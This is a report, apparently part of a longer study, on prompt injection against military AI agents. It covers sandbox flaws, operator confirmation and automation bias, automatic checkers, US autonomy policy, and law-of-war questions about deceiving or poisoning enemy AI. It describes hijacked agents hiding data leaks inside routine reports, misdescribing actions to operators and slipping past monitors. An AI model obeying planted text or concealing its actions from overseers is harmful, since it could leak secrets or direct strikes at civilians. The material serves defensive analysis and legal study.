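Sandboxes, like other software, have flaws. The AI Now Institute points to two vulnerabilities in the sandbox of Anthropic's coding agent that became public in early 2026. If an injection gets an agent to run a program, that program could use a similar flaw to escape to the host computer, although AI Now's experiment did not try this. Developers can fix known flaws, but the fixes protect only the units that receive the updates. An agent that can't run programs is safer in this respect than one that runs them in a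 sandbox.

Users also have reasons to remove limits that work, because they can't leave an agent alone with a long task if it keeps stopping for permission. The pressure to remove them would be greater in war, since a launcher may drive away while an officer waits for a second source to confirm the target. A commander who has repeatedly seen the second-source rule block strikes on genuine targets may waive it.

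Army Cyber Command plans to loosen its agents' limits as they learn, which is a reasonable way to handle ordinary mistakes but is less suited to injection. An agent could complete 10,000 tasks without error simply because nobody had attacked it. Only tests with malicious instructions planted in the agent's inputs would give useful evidence of whether it was ready for more privileges.

One protection is to prevent people under pressure from changing the most important limits. In Trident, an administrator sets the outermost rules before deployment, and neither the agent nor its user can override them during a task. An army could give that role to a headquarters away from the fighting. Units would then lose some targets while waiting for permission, and the headquarters would have to be willing to refuse it.

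## Can an operator's confirmation stop an injected action?

Operator confirmation means that a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. It can stop an injected action, but it works worst when requests are frequent and time is short, as would often be the case in war. In one test with more than 1,000 people, about six in seven approved a plainly dangerous command that appeared among routine ones.

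### What the operator has to see

To make a real decision, an operator must see the true action, have evidence that the agent did not supply, have time to weigh it, and be free to refuse. An injection can hide the true action and deprive the operator of independent evidence, because a hijacked agent may also write the summary the operator reads.

Suppose a planted page causes the agent sorting the captured crate to attach secret database entries to its daily report. If the agent writes its own confirmation request, the officer may see only "Send daily report to 4th Brigade?" and unknowingly approve the leak. Most scenarios in Gray Swan's contest required similar concealment.

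Ordinary code can solve part of this problem by copying the recipient, the attachments and the exact command from the tool call to the screen, so the agent can't misdescribe them. But an accurate display can still be hard to understand. An officer can't tell from a grid reference whether it marks a launcher or a school, and a long computer command can hide a harmful step among many harmless ones.

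Independent evidence is harder to provide. If the officer asks a hijacked agent why it proposed striking a building, it can quote the page that names the building as a headquarters and leave out the building's entry on the no-strike list.

Confirmation also applies only to actions the agent proposes. If an injection makes the agent rate a page as worthless or leave a warning out of a summary, the operator has no proposed action to reject.

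### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August.

Neither figure proves that users were careless. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would approve too. The approval rate doesn't show whether users refused the few dangerous commands.

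Anthropic tested whether human confirmation stops dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one confirmation request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the checker missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

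Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the checker doing well. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had much less reason to look carefully than a soldier approving a strike. But the dangerous command was in plain view, and a hijacked agent that could disguise its request might get even more approvals.

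Anthropic found that 62% of users had also at some point bypassed confirmation requests entirely or told Claude Code not to ask again about certain commands. The AI Now Institute concludes from such "prompt fatigue" that human oversight is not enough to make agents safe when people work under time pressure.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

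People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Not every change was a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

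That study included few soldiers, if any. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including the ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

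This is encouraging evidence that military training reduces automation bias, or that the people who seek it are less prone to that bias. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials implies that it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice.

The cadets' task was easier than judging an injected proposal, because they could check the advice against a picture that the AI had not chosen. They also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). Trusting a well-tested system more is normally sensible, but a hijacked agent keeps its good test record, and its operator may have watched it work correctly for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a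 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### A thousand targets in a day

A thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider each target. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war.

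Human attention per target is a better measure, and it has fallen. Kahn and colleagues note that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose each group had to handle 1,000 targets a day with half its people on duty at any time. The larger group could spend 24 hours of work on each target, and the smaller one about 14 minutes. Much of the work saved was probably routine, but someone doing it might have noticed a mistake.

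The best-known claim about hasty approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli AI system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* cited unnamed intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked as a suspected militant in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

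Based on later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving each officer more time would have changed less than it seems, because the rules would still have allowed strikes on uncertain targets.

### Why most alarms would be false

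If injections are rare, even attentive operators will raise mostly false alarms, as filters do on ordinary documents. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is injected, and that operators flag 90% of the injected proposals and 5% of the sound ones. The share of flags that point to a real injection is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0018,$$

or about 0.2%. Out of 10,000 proposals, operators would flag about 500 sound ones to catch, on average, 0.9 injected ones. If each flag took ten minutes to investigate, that would be more than 80 hours of work. A commander who saw hundreds of flags lead nowhere might start to overrule them, and operators might stop raising them.

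The assumed 90% detection rate is also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. At a 90% detection rate, at least half of operators' flags would be correct only if they wrongly flagged no more than about one sound proposal in 11,000.

The problem is less severe if operators also flag ordinary mistakes. If another 1% of proposals contained an error with no enemy involved, and operators caught 90% of those too, about 16% of flags would be justified, which might be enough to keep operators checking. This is a good reason to ask them whether a proposal is wrong, rather than whether an enemy has tampered with it.

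Operators can also make deadly mistakes by distrusting good advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the airliner down.

### Better ways to ask for approval

The simplest remedy is to ask less often, and only about irreversible actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. The gap suggests that people do think when a decision seems to matter, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Sahoo proposes that a military agent present its series of tool calls in advance, with an estimate of how hard their effects would be to reverse. Software outside the agent would have to make that estimate, because an injection could cause the agent to understate the difficulty.

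Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. An operator can quickly correct a label on a shared map, but the correction comes too late if a pilot has already dropped a bomb because of the wrong label.

An officer who sees the raw sources can catch an agent that has distorted them. Software could show the captured page next to the claim the agent based on it, along with the no-strike entries for the area. Checking these takes time, and the officer may not read the enemy's language. Raw sources also do little against a good forgery, because the officer would see the same false statement the agent saw. There seems to be no published test of whether raw sources help operators catch injected proposals.

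A second channel can check an agent's actions without relying on the agent's account of them. Anthropic's automatic checker receives the user's requests and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the material it has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't sway the checker with explanations, and planted text can't reach the checker directly. In Anthropic's tests, the checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its orders. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

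A military version could have the same trouble with broad orders. If a commander has told an agent to help destroy launchers in a sector, a request to strike any point in that sector may look authorized. A checker without access to the captured page also can't detect that the coordinates came from it. The checker could stop an agent from mailing secrets to a stranger, but a strike request would also need to be checked against a sensor reading or record that didn't come from the enemy.

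Trainers could make up for the shortage of real injections by slipping fake injected proposals into an operator's normal work, much as airport security software projects images of weapons into scans of real bags. If 50 of 10,000 proposals were fakes, about one flag in 12 would be correct at the detection rates assumed earlier, instead of fewer than one in 500. Operators would get practice and quick feedback, and commanders would learn how many fakes got through. But the software would have to remove every fake before it could reach a weapon, and an operator might mistake a real attack for a drill. Sahoo suggests testing the agents themselves in a similar way, by sending them small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to check that they still obey.

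Finally, a delay between approval and action gives other people a chance to object. The delay does little harm when an agent is releasing a report to an ally, and a ten-minute wait would often be acceptable before it disconnects a server in peacetime. Fixed rules have to set the delay, since planted text might cause an agent to mark its request as urgent.

### When there are only seconds

A missile that flies at 300 meters per second and first appears on radar 27 kilometers away arrives in 90 seconds. If tracking it and getting an interceptor to it take 60 of those seconds, the crew has 30 left to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has three seconds for each. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide.

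At that speed, there is no time for a delay, for reading raw documents or for a second officer's review. Training can still help because it happens beforehand. A second channel can also help if it is automatic and feeds the crew's screen directly, such as a signal from an aircraft that identifies it as friendly. Interlocks still work because software can check an object's speed and position almost instantly. The operator can only watch the system and stop it, and most of the judgment goes into deciding when to switch it on and with which limits.

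A language-model agent is of little use in those last seconds, when the important facts are radar readings. An injection could do more damage hours earlier, for instance by making an agent leave a flight off the list of friendly aircraft that the crew will use. Someone would then still have time to compare the list with the original flight plans.

### What US policy asks of operators

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. It also exempts some systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exempt systems include those that defend bases and ships against sudden or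 massed attacks under an operator's supervision.

The first version of this policy, from 2012, listed enemy deception such as spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that could lead a weapon to hit an unintended target, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

The directive applies less clearly to agents that only propose targets. Its definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An officer who approves a target that an agent found, ranked and described may count as having selected it, even if the officer checked nothing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software and people leading to a strike should count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

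In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, in words quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

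Congress may write the standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would make the requirement harder to drop, but an officer's one-click approval of an agent's summary might still formally satisfy it.

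Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that a Pentagon targeting doctrine approved in April allows AI a larger role in designating targets, a step that comes before the operator's confirmation. Few people are available to judge whether the remaining human review is adequate. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February.

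## Is it lawful to feed deceptive inputs to an enemy's AI?

The law of war allows armies to deceive each other about nearly everything except legal protection, and it makes no exception for software. Planting a false report or a misleading sign for an enemy's AI is therefore usually lawful. It is unlawful if it misuses the signals that protect hospitals or surrendering soldiers, or if it directs a weapon at civilians. Lawyers disagree about how the law treats deception that fools only a machine, and about who counts as the attacker when planted text redirects an enemy's weapon. No court is known to have ruled on either question.

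### The rules and whom they bind

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It has more than 170 parties (Buchan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*), but the United States and Israel are not among them. Its rules bind those two countries only where the rules are also customary law, meaning that states generally follow them because they believe the law requires it.

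Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. An example is raising a white flag and then shooting the soldiers who come to accept the surrender. A ruse also misleads the enemy, but without exploiting legal protection.

| Articles | Rule | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Review new weapons for legality | Does so as policy, but denies that custom requires it |
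| 37(1) | Do not kill, injure or capture an enemy by perfidy | Accepts the core ban, but disputes which harms it covers |
| 37(2) | Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation are allowed | Accepts |
| 38 | Do not misuse the red cross, the flag of truce or similar signs | Accepts |
| 39 | Do not use neutral uniforms, or enemy uniforms in attacks or to shield operations | Accepts a ban on fighting in enemy uniform, but not the wider ban |
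| 48–58 | Attack only military targets (distinction), avoid excessive civilian harm (proportionality) and take feasible precautions | Accepts these principles, but not every detail of the wording |

Price (2020), writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, points out that the perfidy rule applies only when the deception leads to a harm the rule covers. Sending a few soldiers forward under a flag of truce just to delay the enemy doesn't break it. That is still illegal, because the ban on misusing flags of truce and recognized emblems is absolute. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) gives the reason for such bans: if armies could fake every signal, nobody could trust any of them. (Articles of War is a legal blog published by the Lieber Institute at West Point.)

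### Six ways to deceive an enemy's AI

These rules predate language models and don't mention prompt injection, so the answers below are interpretations.

| Deception | Is it lawful? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sign makes a drone ignore a tank | Yes, if it claims no protected status | It works like camouflage |
| Planted text makes an agent take a command post for a hospital | Doubtful, and no if it misuses an emblem | It abuses medical protection |
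| A false surrender signal that only a machine reads leads to an ambush | Disputed | Perfidy may require deceiving a person |
| An injection turns a weapon on the enemy's own troops | Yes, within limits on civilian harm | Enemy troops are lawful targets |
| An injection turns a weapon on civilians | No | It is an attack on civilians |
| An injection only steals data | Generally yes | The law of war permits gathering information about an enemy |

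*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) is the most detailed legal study of such methods. It covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data, so applying it to prompt injection takes some inference.

Kwik compares making soldiers invisible to an AI to camouflage, but is less sure about making the AI label them as civilians or Red Cross staff. Someone using a computed pattern may know only that the enemy's weapon did not fire, not which label the model assigned, so it is harder to establish that they intended to abuse legal protection. Intent is easier to establish with a written sign, because anyone who paints "ambulance" on a tank knows that ambulances are legally protected.

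Disguising a command post as a hospital is harder to classify. If the disguise is meant only to avoid a strike, it may not break the perfidy rule, because it kills nobody. The ban on misusing emblems would apply if the planted page carried a red cross, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a sentence that merely calls the building a hospital. According to Price, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree on a similar question, whether an email that falsely appeared to come from a Red Cross address would break the law.

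A similar trick would make an AI detect dozens of nonexistent civilians around a target, so that its user calls off the strike. Using real civilians as human shields is illegal. Kwik's first instinct is that inventing civilians doesn't break this rule, because the deception puts nobody in danger, but Kwik accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

Injecting an order for an enemy's AI to fire on the enemy's own troops resembles posing as an enemy headquarters, which is a traditional ruse. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* limits the use of enemy uniforms and insignia but does not extend those limits to enemy codes and passwords. The attacker still may not direct fire at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

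Stealing data causes no injury or damage, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 allowed armies to gather information about an enemy. The enemy may still punish a spy it catches. But armies must respect the computer systems of medical units, so an injection that disrupted a hospital's system while copying its files could be illegal.

### Is it perfidy if only a machine is fooled?

In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts medical identification codes. The codes deceive no person, but they lead an enemy surveillance system to label the convoy as medical, and the weapons connected to the system hold fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that cause human casualties.

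White, Kwik and Velenczei regard this as perfidy. They argue that perfidy depends on whether the false signal made the enemy's system act as the law requires, not on whether the system believed anything. Otherwise, they say, the law would create a "compliance paradox": the more reliably an army's AI respected medical signals, the easier it would be to ambush, so the army would have a reason to build weapons that ignored those signals.

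Price argues the opposite from the treaty's wording. The rule protects an "adversary" from being killed, injured or captured, and only people can suffer those things. It also uses the word "confidence", which Price takes to mean human trust. The American law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that other rules already protect people from most of the harm that deceiving a computer could cause.

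The Tallinn Manual's experts had also disagreed about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. In their example, a pacemaker accepts a false software update from an attacker and later kills its wearer. Most of them called this perfidy, but a minority replied that perfidy requires betraying the confidence of a human.

Two of the three scholars who support the wider reading had earlier leaned against it. In a 2024 article, Kwik preferred the view that machines can't be fooled in the legal sense because they only execute their programming. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that an autonomous AI had a highly limited capacity, perhaps none, to be deceived under the perfidy rule.

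The wider reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a false medical signal undermines trust in real ones no matter who receives it. The narrower reading would probably do better in a criminal trial, because the International Criminal Court must interpret crimes strictly and its definition of the crime refers to persons.

There may be a way to reconcile them. A commander who programs a weapon to hold fire when it detects a red cross has trusted that signal in advance, so a false red cross arguably betrays the commander's confidence. Kwik's 2024 article considers a similar argument, in which the machine is an extension of its user's will. The Tallinn Manual also accepts that the person deceived need not be the victim. If a false email about a surrender persuades a commander to send out a unit, the enemy's ambush of that unit is perfidy even if nobody in it saw the email. But that commander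 believed a particular surrender was real, whereas a commander who wrote a general rule months earlier had no belief about the convoy that later exploited it.

In practice, this problem would often not arise. If an agent reads a false surrender message and an officer calls off a strike because of the agent's report, the message has deceived a person. Faking medical codes could also be illegal even if it isn't perfidy, because an annex to Additional Protocol I provides for radio and radar signals that identify medical transport, and Article 38 of the Protocol forbids misusing them.

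The gap is widest for inputs that no person would recognize as a protective signal. White, Kwik and Velenczei give the example of apparent noise that an AI interprets as a medical convoy. An injection that tells an agent to classify certain trucks as medical could fall into the same gap, because it displays no emblem and a human may never see it. They would call it perfidy if someone deliberately designed it and then used the agent's restraint to kill.

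### When does planted text count as an attack?

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against an enemy, whether in offense or in defense. Planting a sentence in an AI's input isn't violent in itself, and neither is releasing a computer virus, so lawyers increasingly look at the consequences of such acts. Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

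Whether the deception counts as an attack or only a countermeasure determines what the deceiver must do beforehand. An attacker must check that the target is military, take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, and refrain if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone using a countermeasure must still take constant care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to weigh the expected harm against the advantage.

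Kwik proposes deciding the question by what the deceiver intends and can foresee. The table applies Kwik's five categories to language-model agents.

| Deceiver's aim | Example | Is it the deceiver's attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit enemy forces | An injected order gives the location of the enemy's own artillery | Yes |
| Hit civilians | An injected order gives the location of a market | Yes, and an illegal one |
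| Make the enemy waste shots on anything | False reports describe tanks all over a region | Yes, if the harm is foreseeable |
| Make a weapon hold fire | A sign hides a tank from a drone | Usually not |
| Make the system unreliable | Planted text causes random errors in an agent's reports | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The *Oslo Manual* (2020), another study by legal experts, is more lenient toward deceivers. Under its rules, someone who takes over a weapon becomes responsible for its use in proportion to how much control they have and for how long. Someone with partial control takes on an attacker's duties if they choose what the weapon hits or intend it to strike indiscriminately. If the deceiver only foresees indiscriminate strikes, those duties seem to stay with the side that fired the weapon. Kwik disagrees because that side often can't detect the manipulation in time, so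 nobody could protect civilians.

William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, distinguishes choosing a weapon's target from a "parry", which only deflects the weapon. In Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby writes that a country has probably become the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm, but probably not if it only knocks the missile off course. Boothby acknowledges that many cases fall in between and are hard to classify.

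Boothby's distinction works well for a crew that jams an incoming missile, because the crew may have only seconds and can't calculate where the missile will land. Kwik's test seems better suited to planted text, whose author may have had weeks to consider the consequences. The two approaches often lead to the same result. Someone who injects coordinates is choosing a target, so the injection would probably count as an attack under both. A sign that hides a tank is not an attack under Boothby's distinction, and usually not under Kwik's test.

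Some countries define attacks more broadly. Buchan explains that, for some states, disabling a computer system can be an attack even without physical damage, citing Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand. On that view, an injection that made a targeting agent unusable could count as an attack. The broader definition would matter little if the agent ran on purely military computers, which are lawful targets, but much more if the injection also disrupted a commercial service that hospitals relied on.

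### Who answers for civilians killed by a redirected weapon?

A deceiver who intends to kill civilians is responsible for their deaths even if the enemy's weapon fires the shots. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) describes a hypothetical army that has a vendor hand out turtle figurines at a village market. A pattern on the shells makes the occupying army's AI sentry guns misidentify the figurines as rifles, and the guns shoot dozens of villagers. Kwik concludes that handing out the figurines was an attack on civilians and possibly a war crime.

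The answer is less clear when the deceiver aimed at soldiers or only wanted to divert enemy fire. In the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighborhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that Britain wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy English homes.

Under Kwik's approach, the deceiver's duties depend on how well they can predict the harm. Someone who poisons a model that the enemy will use next month, in an unknown place, can't reasonably estimate how many civilians it might kill. Someone who plants a hidden trigger and chooses when to activate it can predict much more. An injection usually falls between the two. Its author can specify what the agent should do, but may not know when the agent will read the text, which tools it has or whether it will follow the instructions.

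A low success rate doesn't necessarily make the harm unforeseeable. Suppose an army plants 1,000 pages, each with a 0.1% chance of redirecting a strike onto a crowded street. On average, the plan would redirect one strike, even though a lawyer who considered each page separately might call the risk remote. Judging the whole plan therefore makes more sense, although neither manual appears to address this situation.

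Kwik points out that when a language model only advises an officer, the planted text isn't the direct cause of any deaths, because the officer makes the decision. It then matters whether the officer acted reasonably and whether the deceiver could foresee that the officer would follow the bad advice. Most people in Anthropic's published test approved a dangerous command, so a deceiver could hardly claim to have been certain that a human check would catch the injection.

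The officer's own responsibility depends on what the officer knew and could reasonably have found out. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, notes that armies often need accurate information to meet their legal duties. An officer who bombed a field hospital because of a planted page might not be guilty of a crime if the officer had made reasonable checks of the target. An officer who approved the strike without looking at the no-strike list would be much harder to excuse.

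More than one side can be at fault. An army has to obey the law even when its enemy doesn't, so proving that the enemy planted an injection doesn't excuse an army that ignored obvious signs of it.

Kwik and Boothby both accept that it is difficult to prove what the deceiver intended. Planted text may be better evidence of intent than a colored pattern, since an order to strike a school leaves little doubt about its purpose, but it doesn't prove who wrote it. The side that fielded the agent may be the only one with the records needed to investigate, and it has an interest in blaming its enemy. Boothby also asks whether criminal law can be sensibly applied if one AI chose the target and another interfered with it.

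### What must the side that fields the agent do?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a country must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. Buchan argues that even countries that haven't joined the protocol must check weapons before using them, because the Geneva Conventions require every party to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it.

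An agent can need a review even if it doesn't fire anything. Buchan treats AI that helps people choose targets as a means of warfare, even if a human makes the final decision. By that standard, Agent Network would need a review, but an agent that formats memos would not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an agent that proposes targets might not need one unless lawyers considered it an essential part of a weapon system.

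An AI system's vulnerability to hijacking can affect the outcome of the review. Buchan argues that technical experts have to convince the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If such limits aren't possible or don't work well enough, they may have to reject it.

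A weapons review of an agent built for document exploitation should cover injections in enemy documents. One could object that reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not its misuse, and that an enemy's injection could be called misuse. But reading enemy documents is this agent's normal use, and its operators should expect some of them to contain injections.

Buchan also argues that a material change requires a new review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel doesn't count, but modifying defensive software so that it can attack enemy networks does. Replacing an agent's underlying model should probably count if the agent helps choose targets, since resistance to injection varies greatly between models. If the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, it may have to repeat these reviews often.

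An army also needs to check whether its own AI might deceive illegally. A system trained by trial and error could learn to fake surrender because doing so stops the enemy from shooting. According to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026), Velenczei proposed a four-step "perfidy review" at a workshop in Singapore in April. Reviewers would examine what signals a system can send and whether its training rewards deception, then have a red team test it. A person would also have to oversee any use of signals that indicate protected status.

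An army still has duties after its weapon passes a review. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it turns out not to be. Kwik adds that the user of an AI system must monitor it, make it resistant to manipulation and step in if it starts to endanger civilians. An army that released a badly poisoned weapon could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

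Using an agent that is known to be open to hijacking might break these rules. The best argument that it doesn't is that enemies can interfere with almost any weapon, and the law requires only feasible precautions. Kwik also limits the user's responsibility to manipulations that the user could foresee and identify. But developers publish how often injections succeed, so an army can foresee the general danger even if it can't predict the exact wording of an injection.

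The answer should depend on what the agent can do and what checks surround it. Letting a vulnerable agent send coordinates to a weapon without an independent check would be hard to defend if one was feasible. But a vulnerable agent that only added warnings to a human team's list might help the team notice more schools and hospitals, so using it could be a sensible precaution. An army that discovered a successful injection and kept using the agent unchanged would find that decision much harder to justify if another injection succeeded.

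### What changes in peacetime?

Most of the law of war applies only once an armed conflict has begun. In Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026), White argues that this leaves a gap for data poisoning, which countries are most likely to carry out before a conflict. Harm that appears during a war doesn't bring the earlier poisoning under the law of war. Other rules, such as those on sovereignty and the use of force, still apply in peacetime, but White told the Singapore workshop that they offer only partial guidance.

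White suggests relying on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule covers a case. White acknowledges that lawyers usually confine the clause to armed conflict. Buchan sees the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules rather than a separate obligation, so it may not be enough to make peacetime poisoning illegal.

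Aaron Conti, an American military lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should secretly poison rivals' military AI, even in peacetime. Conti says American rules on covert action allow this if the president approves and Congress is notified, but these domestic rules can't settle whether an operation is legal under international law. Conti would use the principles of distinction and proportionality as guides even where they aren't legally binding, and warns that an enemy whose poisoned system killed civilians might blame the United States.

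An injection planted in peacetime can also take effect during a later war, for example if an agent reads an old web page. Whoever planted it can often edit or delete the page, but usually cannot do the same to data a model has already learned from. Leaving a dangerous page online after fighting starts could therefore count as a wartime decision, to which the duty to take constant care to spare civilians might apply. The Lieber Institute is preparing a manual on AI and the law of war, which NUS CIL expects in 2028. The manual will interpret existing law and cannot create new rules.
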